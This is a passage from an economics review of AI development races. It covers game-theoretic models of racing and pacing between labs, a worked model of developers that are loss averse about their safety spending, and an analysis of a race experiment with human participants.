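In one of their examples α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and h is 0.9. The leader is at the safety threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. The leader's prospects, per unit of its current profit, are:

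| What the leader does | What the rival does | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Slows to the threshold's speed | Draws level, then slows too | 0.370 |
| Races | Races | 0.345 |
| Slows, then races once the rival draws level | Races throughout | 0.340 |

A leader will let the rival catch up if she expects it to slow down later, but will race if she expects it to keep racing. Her preferences are the same in both cases. The laggard also has a reason to hurry that doesn't depend on loss aversion. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm, so the laggard can increase its profits by catching up without making a disaster more likely.

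Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. The safety threshold rises on its own in this model, so a firm can give safety more time by waiting, but it cannot pay to raise the threshold faster.

### Whether one firm's caution makes others cautious

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to slower and safer work. According to UChicago Harris, if the commitment is convincing, competitors should slow down as well, and everyone can be better off. Armstrong and colleagues' model implies something similar when capabilities are public, at least if the runner-up is careful, because the leader can then add safety and still win. But if the leader adds too much, the runner-up does better by undercutting it on safety.

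In Gan's model, how rivals respond when one lab slows down depends on the size of the prize. Their odds of winning improve, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down too. With three or more labs, a further month's head start also improves a rival's odds by more than it did before, which is a reason to speed up. For small changes, rivals slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each lab keeps whether or not it wins, where N is the number of labs, and speed up if it is less. With three labs, the dividing line is a prize worth three times that value, which is Gan's main case.

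Large changes do slow the rivals in that case, but only partly. If one lab cuts its research share from 50% to 0.06%, the level under the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. Labs would also keep racing if they were made to spend more on safety. If all three had to put 25% of their computing power into safety, they would raise capability research to 75%, and the risk would still be 54%. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which audits safety but sets no speed limit, won't slow the race.

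Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study release dates instead of safety budgets in *AI Safety and Competition*, a Toulouse School of Economics working paper. Each of two firms can release its model in the first period, or test it and release it in the second. Suppose tests catch every unsafe model, each firm's model has an independent 30% chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe release costs three times what a safe one earns in a period. Suppose also that the first firm to release a safe model keeps 80% of the market in the second period, and that both periods count equally.

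If the rival waits, a firm that releases now expects to lose 0.20 at once and gain about 0.15 later from its larger market share, so it waits too. If the rival releases now, a firm that also releases shares both the market and the liability. Its immediate loss is then only 0.10 and its later gain is still about 0.15, so it releases as well. Each firm expects 0.455 if both wait and 0.355 if both release. In both cases the firms are maximising expected profit, not reacting emotionally, although Choi and colleagues call the second outcome a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out".

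Their model can also produce the reverse, where a hasty rival makes the other firm more cautious. If the two firms' AI systems are likely to share the same faults and testing misses many of them, a firm may hold back to see what happens to its rival's release.

### Whether a rival's past position matters

In the models by Armstrong and colleagues, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and Gan, each developer chooses once, so it has no earlier position to compare with its current one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the patterns of racing and pacing depend only on the two firms' current capabilities and the current safety threshold, so a firm that has just lost a long lead behaves the same as one that has always been level with its rival.

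Past behaviour can also matter because it changes what a firm expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that pace as long as both have always paced, and race forever once either has stopped. If the hazard never exceeds the upper limit in the table, the threat of permanent racing sustains pacing whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing. A firm that no longer expects restraint from its rival might then react strongly to something the rival did a year ago.

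A rival's past position also matters when its current one is secret. Suppose each firm learns of the other's progress only after a delay. With a constant hazard of 0.9 in the example above, pacing can last only if the delay is shorter than about 0.61 time units in the model. After a delay of that length, a firm that secretly raced would lead by about 0.30, three times the leader's head start in the example. In the two-period release model, an early release leaves the rival with more customers, but a newcomer that knew the current market shares would not need to know how they arose.

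### The assumption of well-informed, unified firms

An obvious objection to these models is that real companies don't know the chance of catastrophe, can't see inside their rivals, and consist of people who disagree. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that their model could include less precise information, enmity that differs between teams, or a race that unfolds over time, but held that "the simple model is enough to gain useful insights". Relying on the simple model can mislead, because they found that information is dangerous, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can watch and respond to each other, hiding capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain.

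Fudenberg and Koh relax more of these assumptions in another paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which studies firms that can stop permanently and that endanger everyone only while they are developing. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes further than it would if its rival's technology stayed fixed. In some cases that is no further than a monopolist would go. If firms learn of a stop after a long enough delay, both may race until disaster is certain.

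Doubt about the rival has a similar effect. When each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, and trust is low, both firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or race to the end, and being able to detect sooner that the other has stopped can at first make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

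These extensions cover firms that lack information about their rivals, but the firms still know how the hazard grows with capability. They also treat each firm as a single decision-maker, with no disagreements between safety and sales teams or between investors and the chief executive. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) fits a few fixed strategies to the behaviour of people in a race experiment instead of assuming perfect calculation.

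### What loss aversion would have to add

Ordinary competition already explains why laggards hurry, why leaders cut safety as their lead shrinks, and why firms match a careless rival, so a theory of loss aversion needs to predict something else. The two theories differ most clearly on whether a developer's history matters. Suppose two developers have the same models, money, customers and information, but one led its rivals by six months last year while the other has always been level with its own. Ordinary competition predicts that they will make the same safety decisions, unless a rival has broken an understanding to go slowly. Loss aversion predicts that their decisions will differ if the former leader still treats its old lead as normal.

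A second difference should appear when being ahead becomes less valuable, for instance because customers can easily switch models. In Gan's model, halving κ cuts the racing labs' research share from 50% to 8%. A developer that dislikes being behind for its own sake would slow down less.

The last difference concerns very dangerous races, those above the upper limit in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In these races, a leader at the safety threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. A leader that kept racing might be loss averse, or it might think the danger is smaller, so a test would need evidence of what its managers believed about the risk.

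## A worked model of a developer that is averse to falling behind

A small model can illustrate these differences with numbers, but it is not calibrated to any company. The strength of loss aversion, λ = 2.25, is the median that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from data. The other values are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

### The developer's choice

A developer gives a share s of its resources to safety and the rest to capability, so its speed is 1 − s. Safety work brings it a private benefit of 2b√s, for instance through fewer embarrassing failures. (The square root means that the first few percent help more than later ones.) Each unit of speed is worth p. The developer also compares its speed with that of one rival, which gives a share R to safety. Its lead is (1 − s) − (1 − R), or R − s, and its payoff is

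2b√s + p(1 − s) + η(R − s) if it is ahead or level (s ≤ R)

2b√s + p(1 − s) + ηλ(R − s) if it is behind (s > R)

As before, η is the weight on the comparison. Let b = 0.5, p = 1, η = 0.1 and λ = 2.25. The model unrealistically assumes that the rival takes no customers and creates no danger, so any response to the rival must come from the comparison.

Each extra unit of safety brings a benefit of b/√s, which falls as s rises. The developer keeps adding safety until that benefit equals the cost, so it chooses s = (b/cost)².

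| Situation | Cost of an extra unit of safety | Share given to safety |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison | p = 1 | 25.0% |
| Comparison, λ = 1 | p + η = 1.1 | 20.7% |
| Comparison, λ = 2.25, ahead of the rival | p + η = 1.1 | 20.7% |
| Comparison, λ = 2.25, behind the rival | p + ηλ = 1.225 | 16.7% |

Now suppose the rival and the developer both give 18% to safety. An extra unit of safety would be worth 1.18 to the developer, but adding it would put the developer behind, for a loss of 1.225, so it doesn't add it. Cutting a unit would put it ahead, but the gain of 1.1 is less than the 1.18 it would give up. It therefore stays at 18%, and for the same reason it matches any rival between 16.7% and 20.7%. If the rival gives less than 16.7%, the developer stops at 16.7% and is behind, and if the rival gives more than 20.7%, the developer stays at 20.7% and is ahead.

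With λ = 1, the developer chooses 20.7% whatever the rival does, because R enters its payoff only as a constant. The comparison with the rival still makes it hurry. Clark and Oswald (1998) proved a more general result in *Comparison-concave utility and following behaviour in social and economic settings*. People who care about their relative position follow others only if each further step ahead is worth less than the one before. If every step is worth the same, they ignore what others do, and if each step is worth more, they do the opposite. For a developer that is averse to falling behind, the value of a step drops all at once, at parity.

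However, *For whom does social comparison induce risk-taking?* cites work by Bault and colleagues (2008) in which gloating is stronger than envy, which would put λ below 1. With λ = 0.5, the developer in the model avoids matching its rival's safety spending. It spends 22.7% on safety if the rival spends less than about 21.6%, but only 20.7% if the rival spends more.

### How wide is the matching range?

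The top of the range, (b/(p + η))², doesn't depend on λ. The bottom, (b/(p + ηλ))², rises as loss aversion weakens, so at the lower estimates of λ the developer matches its rival only over a narrow range.

| λ | Where the estimate comes from | Matching range | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | Tversky and Kahneman | 16.7% to 20.7% | 4.0 |
| 1.955 | Brown and colleagues | 17.5% to 20.7% | 3.2 |
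| 1.73 | Brand choice, listed by Healthcare Economist | 18.2% to 20.7% | 2.5 |
| 1.31 | Gambles, listed by Healthcare Economist | 19.5% to 20.7% | 1.1 |

At the lowest value, an outsider who could measure safety budgets only to the nearest percentage point would struggle to detect the range.

Two identical developers can settle on any common level within the range where each one's best response is to match the other. The closest published model is in Bramoullé and Ghiglino's *Status Consumption in Networks* (2024), where people divide their income between ordinary goods and a status good. They compare their status purchases with their neighbours' average and are loss averse about falling below it. Each person's best response has the same three parts as the developer's, including a middle range where they match the average exactly. If incomes are similar enough relative to loss aversion, everyone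 buys the same amount of the status good, even though nobody in the model wants to conform, and any amount within an interval can be an equilibrium. Bhaskar's *Wage Relativities and the Natural Range of Unemployment* (1990) has a similar result for workers who care about their relative wage. Their concern can produce a continuum of possible unemployment rates, and expectations determine which one occurs.

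Developers stop matching each other if they value safety work too differently. In the developer model, their ranges overlap only if one developer's b, the value it places on safety work, is at most about 11% higher than the other's (a ratio of 1.225 to 1.1). Suppose a second developer has b = 0.6. With the comparison but no loss aversion, it would give 29.8% to safety. With loss aversion, it gives 24.0% when facing the first developer, which stays at 20.7%. Loss aversion reduces only the second developer's safety spending because that developer, which values safety more, is the one that falls behind.

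Making the two more alike doesn't necessarily help. If the careful developer's b fell to 0.5, they could end up anywhere from 16.7% to 20.7%. In an example from Bramoullé and Ghiglino, one person has an income of 10, five others have 22 each, and total welfare is 59.95. If a tax gives everyone 20, total welfare can be anywhere between 34.40 and 59.92, depending on which level of status spending people settle on.

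When a developer has several rivals, its safety spending depends on whether it compares itself with their average or with each of them separately. Suppose one rival gives 15% to safety and another gives 19%. A developer that compares itself with their average matches it, at 17%. One that compares itself with each rival separately chooses 18.5%, which puts it behind the faster rival (at 15%) and ahead of the slower one (at 19%).

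Freer, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab*, tested both kinds of comparison, though with students buying digital stickers. Groups of four earned tokens by moving sliders on a screen and could spend them on the stickers, which had no value and vanished after each round. In the last five rounds, participants could revise their purchase after seeing what the others had bought. Those who bought stickers spent roughly one token more for each extra token in the group's average, as matching predicts. But they spent less when the others' purchases were more spread out, which a comparison with the average cannot explain. In the best of seven models, people compare themselves with each peer separately, and the value function is S-shaped with a kink. This supports loss aversion around a peer's level, but it counts against replacing "the rival" in the developer model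 with an industry average.

### When the benchmark is the rival's last choice

A developer usually sees its rival's last choice rather than its current one. Suppose two developers with the original numbers take turns setting their budgets, and each uses the other's last observed choice as its reference point. Both start by giving 20% to safety. One runs short of money and cuts to 18%, and the other copies it. When the first has money again, it stays at 18% because its rival is now there.

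If the first developer cuts below the range, to 10%, the second drops only to 16.7%, and the first then rises back to 16.7%. If both set their budgets at the same time, a cut that lasts one period makes them alternate, with one at 18% and the other at 20%. The cut becomes permanent for both only if the first developer is still short of money when the second copies it.

Increases spread in the same way. If a regulator temporarily made one developer raise its share from 17% to 20%, the other would follow, and neither would have a reason to go back. Both would also gain, because the comparison adds nothing to their payoffs when they are level, and the rest of the payoff is highest when both give 25%. A developer at 16.7% that raises its share to 20.7% by itself loses 0.0026 in the period when it is behind, but gains 0.0064 in every period once its rival has followed. A developer that looked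 two periods ahead and trusted its rival to follow would therefore raise its share first. In the model, shares stay low only if developers are short-sighted or doubt that the other will respond.

### Slowing down together

An agreement lets both developers add safety without either falling behind. At a common level of 18%, an extra unit of safety brings a benefit of 1.18 and a loss of 1 from reduced speed, so each developer gains 0.18 per unit if both add it. A developer that adds it alone loses a further 0.225 from being behind, which leaves it about 0.05 worse off. Under a binding agreement, both would choose 25%, the same level as a developer that doesn't compare itself with its rival.

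Willingness to slow down together is still poor evidence of loss aversion. Even without loss aversion (λ = 1), each developer gives 20.7% to safety when it chooses alone but would prefer that both give 25%. Ordinary competitors in the race models have similar reasons to want a joint slowdown, so an observer can infer little about λ from a company's support for a pacing proposal like the one Fudenberg and Koh cite from Amodei.

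The model makes a more distinctive prediction about what happens after an agreement ends. Suppose both developers give 17% to safety, then agree to give 30% for a year. When the year is up, each takes advantage of its rival's 30% and drops to 20.7%, the top of the range, so 3.7 points of the increase last. If they had agreed to give 19% instead, the whole increase would have lasted. If they had started at 20.7%, none of it would have. A temporary agreement can therefore undo the effect of loss aversion, but it can't leave the developers above the level they would have chosen with λ = 1.

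An agreement may be harder to start than the calculation for a joint slowdown suggests. If both developers go from 18% to 25% but still compare themselves with the other's old pace, each feels behind in the first period even though they are level. Each then has a net loss of about 0.010 in that period, and a gain of about 0.006 in each later one. Announcing the agreement might shift the benchmark at once and avoid this loss, if the managers believe the rival will keep to it.

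### Comparing safety instead of speed

In this version, the developer compares its safety share with its rival's, so being less safe is the loss. The comparison term becomes η(s − R), with any shortfall multiplied by λ. An extra unit of safety still reduces speed, but it also improves the developer's standing, so the net sacrifice is smaller. It is p − η = 0.9 when the developer is safer than its rival and p − ηλ = 0.775 when it is less safe. These values give safety shares of 30.9% and 41.6%, and the developer matches any rival whose share is between them.

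| What the developer compares | Choice with λ = 1 | Matching range with λ = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 20.7% | 16.7% to 20.7% |
| Safety | 30.9% | 30.9% to 41.6% |
| Both, with equal weight | 25.0% | 19.8% to 32.7% |

Changing what the developer compares has a larger effect than any plausible change in λ. With the same dislike of falling short, a developer can give 17% or 41% to safety, depending on the comparison. Comparing safety budgets gives the same result as comparing speed if outspending the rival counts as the loss, because each unit spent on safety in this model reduces speed by one unit.

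The last row describes a developer that dislikes being either slower or less safe than its rival. With λ = 1 the two comparisons cancel out and it chooses 25%, as if it had no rival. With loss aversion, any move away from the rival creates a loss on one measure that outweighs the gain on the other, so the developer imitates its rival over a range of almost 13 points. This mixed motive would make the industry's safety spending more uniform without making it predictably higher or lower.

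Developers that compare safety would also want an agreement to lower safety spending, whereas in the other version of the model an agreement raises it. At a common level of 41.6%, both would be better off if they agreed to cut to 25%. Bramoullé and Ghiglino prove the corresponding result for status goods, where everyone gains if all buy slightly less. The public might well prefer 41.6%, since the model counts only the developers' private benefit from safety.

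### A release gamble

The model so far has straight segments on either side of the kink. Diminishing sensitivity adds a prediction about risk. Suppose a developer is four months behind its rival and can release its next model without finishing the safety tests. There is an even chance that the model holds up and the developer draws level. Otherwise the model fails in public, the company has to withdraw it, and the developer ends up eight months behind. On average it is four months behind either way. Under Tversky and Kahneman's value function, measured in months, the choices are worth:

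| Starting position | Value of staying put | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Four months behind | −7.62 | −7.01 (level or eight months behind) |
| Four months ahead | 3.39 | 3.12 (eight months ahead or level) |

The laggard takes the gamble, but the leader refuses it. As with the investor who is below her reference point, this is due to diminishing sensitivity rather than loss aversion, since λ multiplies both of the laggard's options and cancels out. The effect is small because the exponent, 0.88, is close to 1. The laggard would accept the gamble with a 46% chance of drawing level but not with a 45% chance, so it would give up about a third of a month of average progress for the chance to catch up.

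The effect is larger if the model includes the rest of Tversky and Kahneman's theory, in which people also treat moderate and high probabilities as lower than they are. An even chance counts as about 45% for losses and 42% for gains. The laggard's gamble is then worth −6.37 and the leader's 2.62, and the laggard would accept a chance of drawing level as low as 36%. These figures reflect students' attitudes to money, and the experiments by Linde and Sonnemans showed that people who can at best draw level with a peer sometimes become more cautious.

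Models of ordinary competition predict the same pattern. Cabral's *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (2003) gives conditions under which the leader in an endless race picks a safe technology and the laggard a risky one, because the laggard has nothing to lose. In Cabral and Anderson's *Go For Broke or Play It Safe?*, two players can change how much their relative position fluctuates but not its average course. Patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. Payoffs have an upper and a lower limit, so a player close to the lower limit can't lose much more.

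The two explanations make different predictions when the reference point differs from the current position. Suppose a developer is four months ahead but was eight months ahead last year, and its managers still regard eight months as normal, so they see themselves as four months behind. The leader's gamble now gives them an even chance of returning to their normal lead or falling eight months short of it, by ending up level with their rival. They value the gamble at −7.01 and their present lead at −7.62, so they gamble. Another developer that is also four months ahead, but has never led by more, refuses. In the models by Cabral and by Cabral and Anderson, both developers have the same reason to play safe because their leads are equal.

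### Telling loss aversion from ordinary competition

The model's equations would also describe a company without loss aversion whose profits have a kink at the rival's position. In that case, η and λ would measure the market rather than the managers' feelings, so a test of loss aversion has to rule this explanation out.

Matching and persistence don't show that developers are loss averse. In the race models, firms copy a careless rival without loss aversion. In some of these models either racing or restraint can last, so a temporary shock could move an industry permanently from one to the other. A developer may also copy a rival's cut because it takes the cut as a sign that the work was of little use. Clark and Oswald accept that new information makes people act alike without any concern for status. Matching could even result from customers' loss aversion. Bramoullé and Ghiglino cite Heidhues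 and Kőszegi (2008), in which firms with different costs charge the same price because their customers are loss averse.

Inertia is another explanation. In the experiment by Freer and colleagues, participants who could revise their purchase after seeing everyone else's usually kept it the same. Those who had spent some but not all of their tokens changed their purchase in only 63 of 410 cases. A company that keeps last year's safety budget because nobody reconsidered it would look much like one that is matching a rival whose spending hasn't changed.

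If parity is the reference point, developers should end up exactly level with their rivals more often than a model without loss aversion predicts. Suppose a developer starts with a lead worth 8% of what it could achieve at full speed, and its rival gives 10% to safety. The developer gives 18%, which uses up its lead and leaves the two level. If many developers behaved this way, there would be a cluster of very small gaps between rivals. *Quantifying Loss Averse Tax Manipulation* describes the same pattern among US taxpayers. Those who would owe money at filing try harder to reduce their tax than those expecting a refund, and a disproportionate number end up with a balance close to zero.

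The tax study also shows that one cannot infer λ from such a pattern without knowing what the adjustments cost. The developer model has the same problem. With b = 0.5455, η = 0.2 and λ = 1.68, the matching range is again 16.7% to 20.7%, so even a perfect measurement of the range would not distinguish these values from the earlier ones.

A kink can also be hard to find when data are plentiful. Berger and Pope (2011) reported that basketball teams slightly behind at half-time were more likely to win, which would be consistent with players trying harder to escape a loss. Klein Teeselink and colleagues (2023), in *Does Losing Lead to Winning?*, found no such effect in Australian football, American football or rugby, and in basketball found it only in National Basketball Association games from the original study's period. *Sometimes Losing Leads to Winning* replies with data from 546,628 professional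 games and finds the effect in American professional basketball of the late 1960s and early 1970s and in leagues outside the United States. A few dozen model releases are too few to settle whether AI developers show such a kink, since half a million games have not settled the question for sports teams.

**Unequal responses to equal leads and lags.** Suppose both developers are at 20.7%. If the rival cuts its share by four points and pulls ahead, the developer also cuts by four points. If the rival adds four points and drops back, the developer does nothing. With λ = 1 it ignores both changes. The asymmetry reverses at the other end of the range, 16.7%, where the developer copies an increase and ignores a cut. From the middle, it responds to both. A study that pooled companies from different parts of the range could therefore find no asymmetry even if all of them were loss averse. A study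 that found laggards hurrying more would still need to rule out the market explanation. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, lagging participants were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, but that option also helped them catch up.

Differences between people cause a similar difficulty. In experiments on work and exchange, Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (*De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, 2026) measured each participant's attitude to gains and losses, then tested how they responded to a treatment. Attitudes varied widely, the evidence went against universal loss aversion, and people with different attitudes responded differently to the treatment. Since a developer with λ below 1 moves the opposite way from its rival, averaging its response with that of a loss-averse developer could hide both responses. It would be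 better to first measure the attitudes of the people who make release decisions, then predict each company's response separately.

**No response to one's own evidence.** Bramoullé and Ghiglino derive another sign of a kink, which is that over a middle range of incomes, a person who becomes richer buys no more of the status good. Similarly, a developer matched with its rival at 18% would keep the same budget if the value of safety work, b, rose from 0.467 to 0.520. Without loss aversion (λ = 1), the same change would raise the budget from 18.0% to 22.3%. So a loss-averse developer might learn from its own tests that safety work is more useful than it had thought and still wait for its rival to move. A kink in the market would also keep the budget fixed, and to recognize either case, an outsider would need to know what the company had learned.

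The test that comes closest to isolating the managers' reference point uses a past position that no longer matters. Suppose a rival gave 17% to safety last year because it was short of money, and now gives 20%. Everyone knows that the shortage caused the lower figure and that it is over. A developer that still uses last year's figure as its benchmark gives 17%, while one that uses the current figure gives 20%. An ordinary competitor gives the same share whether it is reminded of last year's figure or the current one, because last year's figure affects neither its sales nor its beliefs about what the rival will do next.

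The disposition effect is evidence of this kind for investors. The price someone paid for a share doesn't affect whether it is worth keeping. But according to *Reference Dependence*, a set of lecture slides, Odean (1998) found that investors held losing stocks for a median of 124 days and winning ones for 104. The losing stocks were also the worse investments, returning 5% in the following year compared with 11.6% for the winners.

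An AI developer's history is harder to treat as irrelevant than a purchase price. A company that lost a six-month lead may also have lost its best researchers or learned that its rival breaks agreements, and either would change an ordinary competitor's decisions. The cleanest version of the test would therefore be an experiment in which the people who decide on releases all see the same current positions, finances and forecasts, and only an outdated fact about the rival varies.

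Anyone testing this model should specify the reference point before looking at the decisions. Blow and Crawford show that models with reference points can fit virtually any data on consumer demand unless the analyst can model the reference point and sensitivity to gains and losses is constant. When they reanalysed cabdrivers' working hours, neither the standard model nor the reference-point model was clearly better overall, though the reference-point model better predicted the behaviour of a significant fraction of individual drivers. Release decisions provide fewer and less comparable observations than the drivers' daily choices, because frontier developers decide on a major release only a few times a year, with a different model and often a different leader each time.

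## Experiments on rivals, losses and unsafe choices

Nobody has yet run that kind of test on the people who decide when to release AI models. The closest experiment put online volunteers in charge of imaginary companies. Others studied how students and finance professionals respond to a peer's pay, a ranking or a rival's effort.

### A race between two imaginary companies

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a race designed by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. Each participant ran a company that competed with one other participant's for "technological supremacy". In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps.

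Unsafe choices also earned players more immediately. In each round, two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If one chose Safe and the other Unsafe, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average.

The company that had gone further by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. The winner then faced a possible setback that would wipe out all her earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which she had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing those earnings. Losers faced no setback.

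For players who never change their choice, these rules give the following expected earnings:

| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, a player does better with Unsafe against either kind of opponent. When it is 60% or 90%, a player does better by following the same plan as the opponent.

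The researchers registered two predictions before collecting data. They expected more Safe choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected participants' willingness to gamble, measured with a choice among six lotteries, to predict Unsafe choices. The results supported neither prediction. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% of the time at 60%. They chose it 64.0% of the time in a 10% condition that the researchers added later.

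### What predicted Unsafe choices

Fernández Domingos and Han then explored what else might explain the 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards. The clearest predictor was the opponent's previous choice. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the log-odds of an Unsafe choice rose by 0.607 (p = 0.002) for a participant who had just chosen Safe and had an average position in the race. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

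The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the log-odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.296 (p = 0.048). A one-step lead would therefore lower a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 43%, and a one-step lag would raise it to 57%. But this estimate comes from a model that controls for each participant's first-round choice. Without that control, the coefficient is −0.238 and not statistically significant (p = 0.113).

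The effect of a lead also depended on what the participant herself had just done. The coefficient for the interaction between her last Unsafe choice and her lead is 0.466 (p = 0.011), which is large enough to reverse the effect. Adding up the coefficients from the version with the first-round control gives:

| Choices in the previous round | Effect of one more step of lead on the log-odds | A 50% chance of Unsafe becomes |
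|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | 43% |
| Own Safe, opponent's Unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
| Own Unsafe, opponent's Safe | +0.170 | 54% |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | 55% |

The last three rows are sums of several estimates, so their margins of error may be wide. Still, participants chose Unsafe more often than Safe, and there is no sign that being ahead made them more careful after an Unsafe choice. In a simpler version of the model without interactions, participants chose Unsafe slightly more often when they were ahead, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level.

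One possible reason is that people get ahead by choosing Unsafe. Habitual risk-takers would then end up in front, which could hide any tendency of a lead to make people more cautious. Controlling for the first choice should remove part of this problem, and the lead coefficients do move in the expected direction when the researchers add this control.

The researchers preregistered a type of analysis that gives each pair of players its own baseline. In this analysis, the coefficient for the opponent's last Unsafe choice falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057), and the one for a lead is −0.286 (p = 0.064). Both have the same sign as in the main analysis, but neither is significant at the 5% level. The participant's own last choice has no clear effect in the main analysis, but in the preregistered one, participants were less likely to choose Unsafe if they had just done so (−0.620, p < 0.001).

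Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting any of these coefficients as causal, because each choice depends on everything both players have done so far. Every participant also had a rival and a prize to win, so the experiment can't show how people would have chosen without competition.

### Why money alone could produce the same pattern

Someone who treats a tie as the reference point and dislikes being behind would take more risks to catch up, as the lagging participants seem to have done after Safe rounds. But the researchers did not measure loss aversion. Their lottery task offered only gains, so it measured only tolerance for risk.

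The rules also gave participants who were behind good financial reasons to choose Unsafe. An Unsafe choice gained half a step on an opponent who chose Safe, and winning was worth 100 units. Even a participant who had given up on winning should have chosen Unsafe, because it paid exactly 1.4 units more per round whatever the opponent did, and only winners could suffer the setback.

A leader who expected to win had the opposite incentive. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, one more Unsafe choice added 6.7 percentage points to her chance of losing more than 100 units. This was an average loss of about 7 units, in exchange for an extra 1.4 in the round. So a participant who cared only about money, and not about being behind, could have become more careful when ahead and less careful when behind. The payoffs for fixed plans also gave participants a financial reason to copy their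 opponent at the two higher risk levels.

The 90% condition might separate the two explanations better. If the opponent always chooses Unsafe, a participant who does the same ties and expects 6.8 units. If she instead chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on, she stays half a step behind, never risks the setback and expects 16.6 units. Someone who only wants money should accept second place, while someone with a strong enough aversion to falling behind would give up almost 10 units to avoid it. The main analysis pools all three risk levels, so it mixes this case with races in which catching up raises expected earnings.

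### Four strategies in a simulated population

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, in which simulated players with fixed strategies meet one another and strategies that earn more tend to spread. An earlier model of this kind, in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), included only players that always follow safety precautions and players that never do. In that model, if ignoring precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast and the race is short, unsafe play spreads when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, even though everyone would do better if all played safe. There was less unsafe play when a few players competed with many others and most competed with only a few. Frontier developers nearly all compete with one another, so they look more like the evenly connected population,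 where this reduction did not appear.

The newer model adds two strategies that copy the opponent's last choice, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When players imitate success reliably, the strategy that always chooses Unsafe dominates when the maximum risk is 10%, the copier that starts with Unsafe dominates at 60%, and the copier that starts with Safe dominates at 90%. The copier that starts with Safe succeeds partly because it falls half a step behind an Unsafe opponent, which lets it avoid the setback. Always choosing Safe is never an equilibrium, because a player who chooses Unsafe once and then copies beats an always-Safe opponent by half a step at very little risk.

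The version of the model that best fits the participants' choices is much noisier. In it, a player comparing two strategies has only a 62% chance of choosing the one that earns 50 units more. This version reproduces the higher rate of Unsafe play at 10% and the similar rates at 60% and 90%. That is a fairly weak test, though, because if all four strategies were equally common, half of all choices would be Unsafe by symmetry, which is not far from the participants' 56% to 64%. The simulated players have no reference point, so loss aversion isn't needed to produce roughly these rates, but the model doesn't rule it out.

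### When only the other person's pay changes

Other experimenters have isolated the effect of the reference point by fixing a peer's pay in advance and letting the participant choose only for herself. Because the peer's pay does not affect what she can earn, she has no ordinary competitive reason to respond to it.

Linde and Sonnemans found that people took fewer risks when they could at best equal their partner's earnings than when they could at worst equal them. In one choice, participants picked between a 67% chance of €22.40 (otherwise €4.70) and a 67% chance of €19.30 (otherwise €11.20). The partner received either €22.40, which the participant could not exceed, or €4.70, which the participant could not fall below. The effect was modest. Across 1,260 matched pairs of choices, the 126 participants chose the same way in 74% of pairs. They were more cautious when the partner earned more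 in 16% of pairs, and less cautious in 10%.

Since nobody could cross the partner's level, these choices provide evidence about the curvature of the value function but little about its kink, the change in slope at that level. Linde and Sonnemans suggest that the function may be steeper below the partner's level but curve the same way on both sides. People would then be loss averse without becoming risk-seeking when they are behind.

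In the working-paper version of *Social Reference Points and Risk Taking*, Schwerter gave participants the chance to earn more than a peer. Each of 67 men first learned whether a peer in the same session would receive €8 or €2. He then chose from a range of lotteries in which a larger prize meant a smaller chance of winning it. For example, he could take €3 for certain or a 63% chance of about €8. Men whose peer would receive €8 took more risk, choosing an average winning chance of 62.9%, compared with 72.7% for men whose peer would receive €2. The difference is 9.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.2.

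Schwerter explains this with loss aversion around the peer's pay. Participants whose peer has €2 will be ahead if they win anything, so they choose a higher chance of winning. Those whose peer has €8 need a bigger prize to avoid being behind, so they accept a lower chance. With a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.25, Schwerter's formulas predict average winning chances of about 70% for the first group and 63% for the second, close to what participants chose. But the formulas also predict that everyone with a richer peer will aim for exactly €8, and nobody did, though two people came within a few cents.

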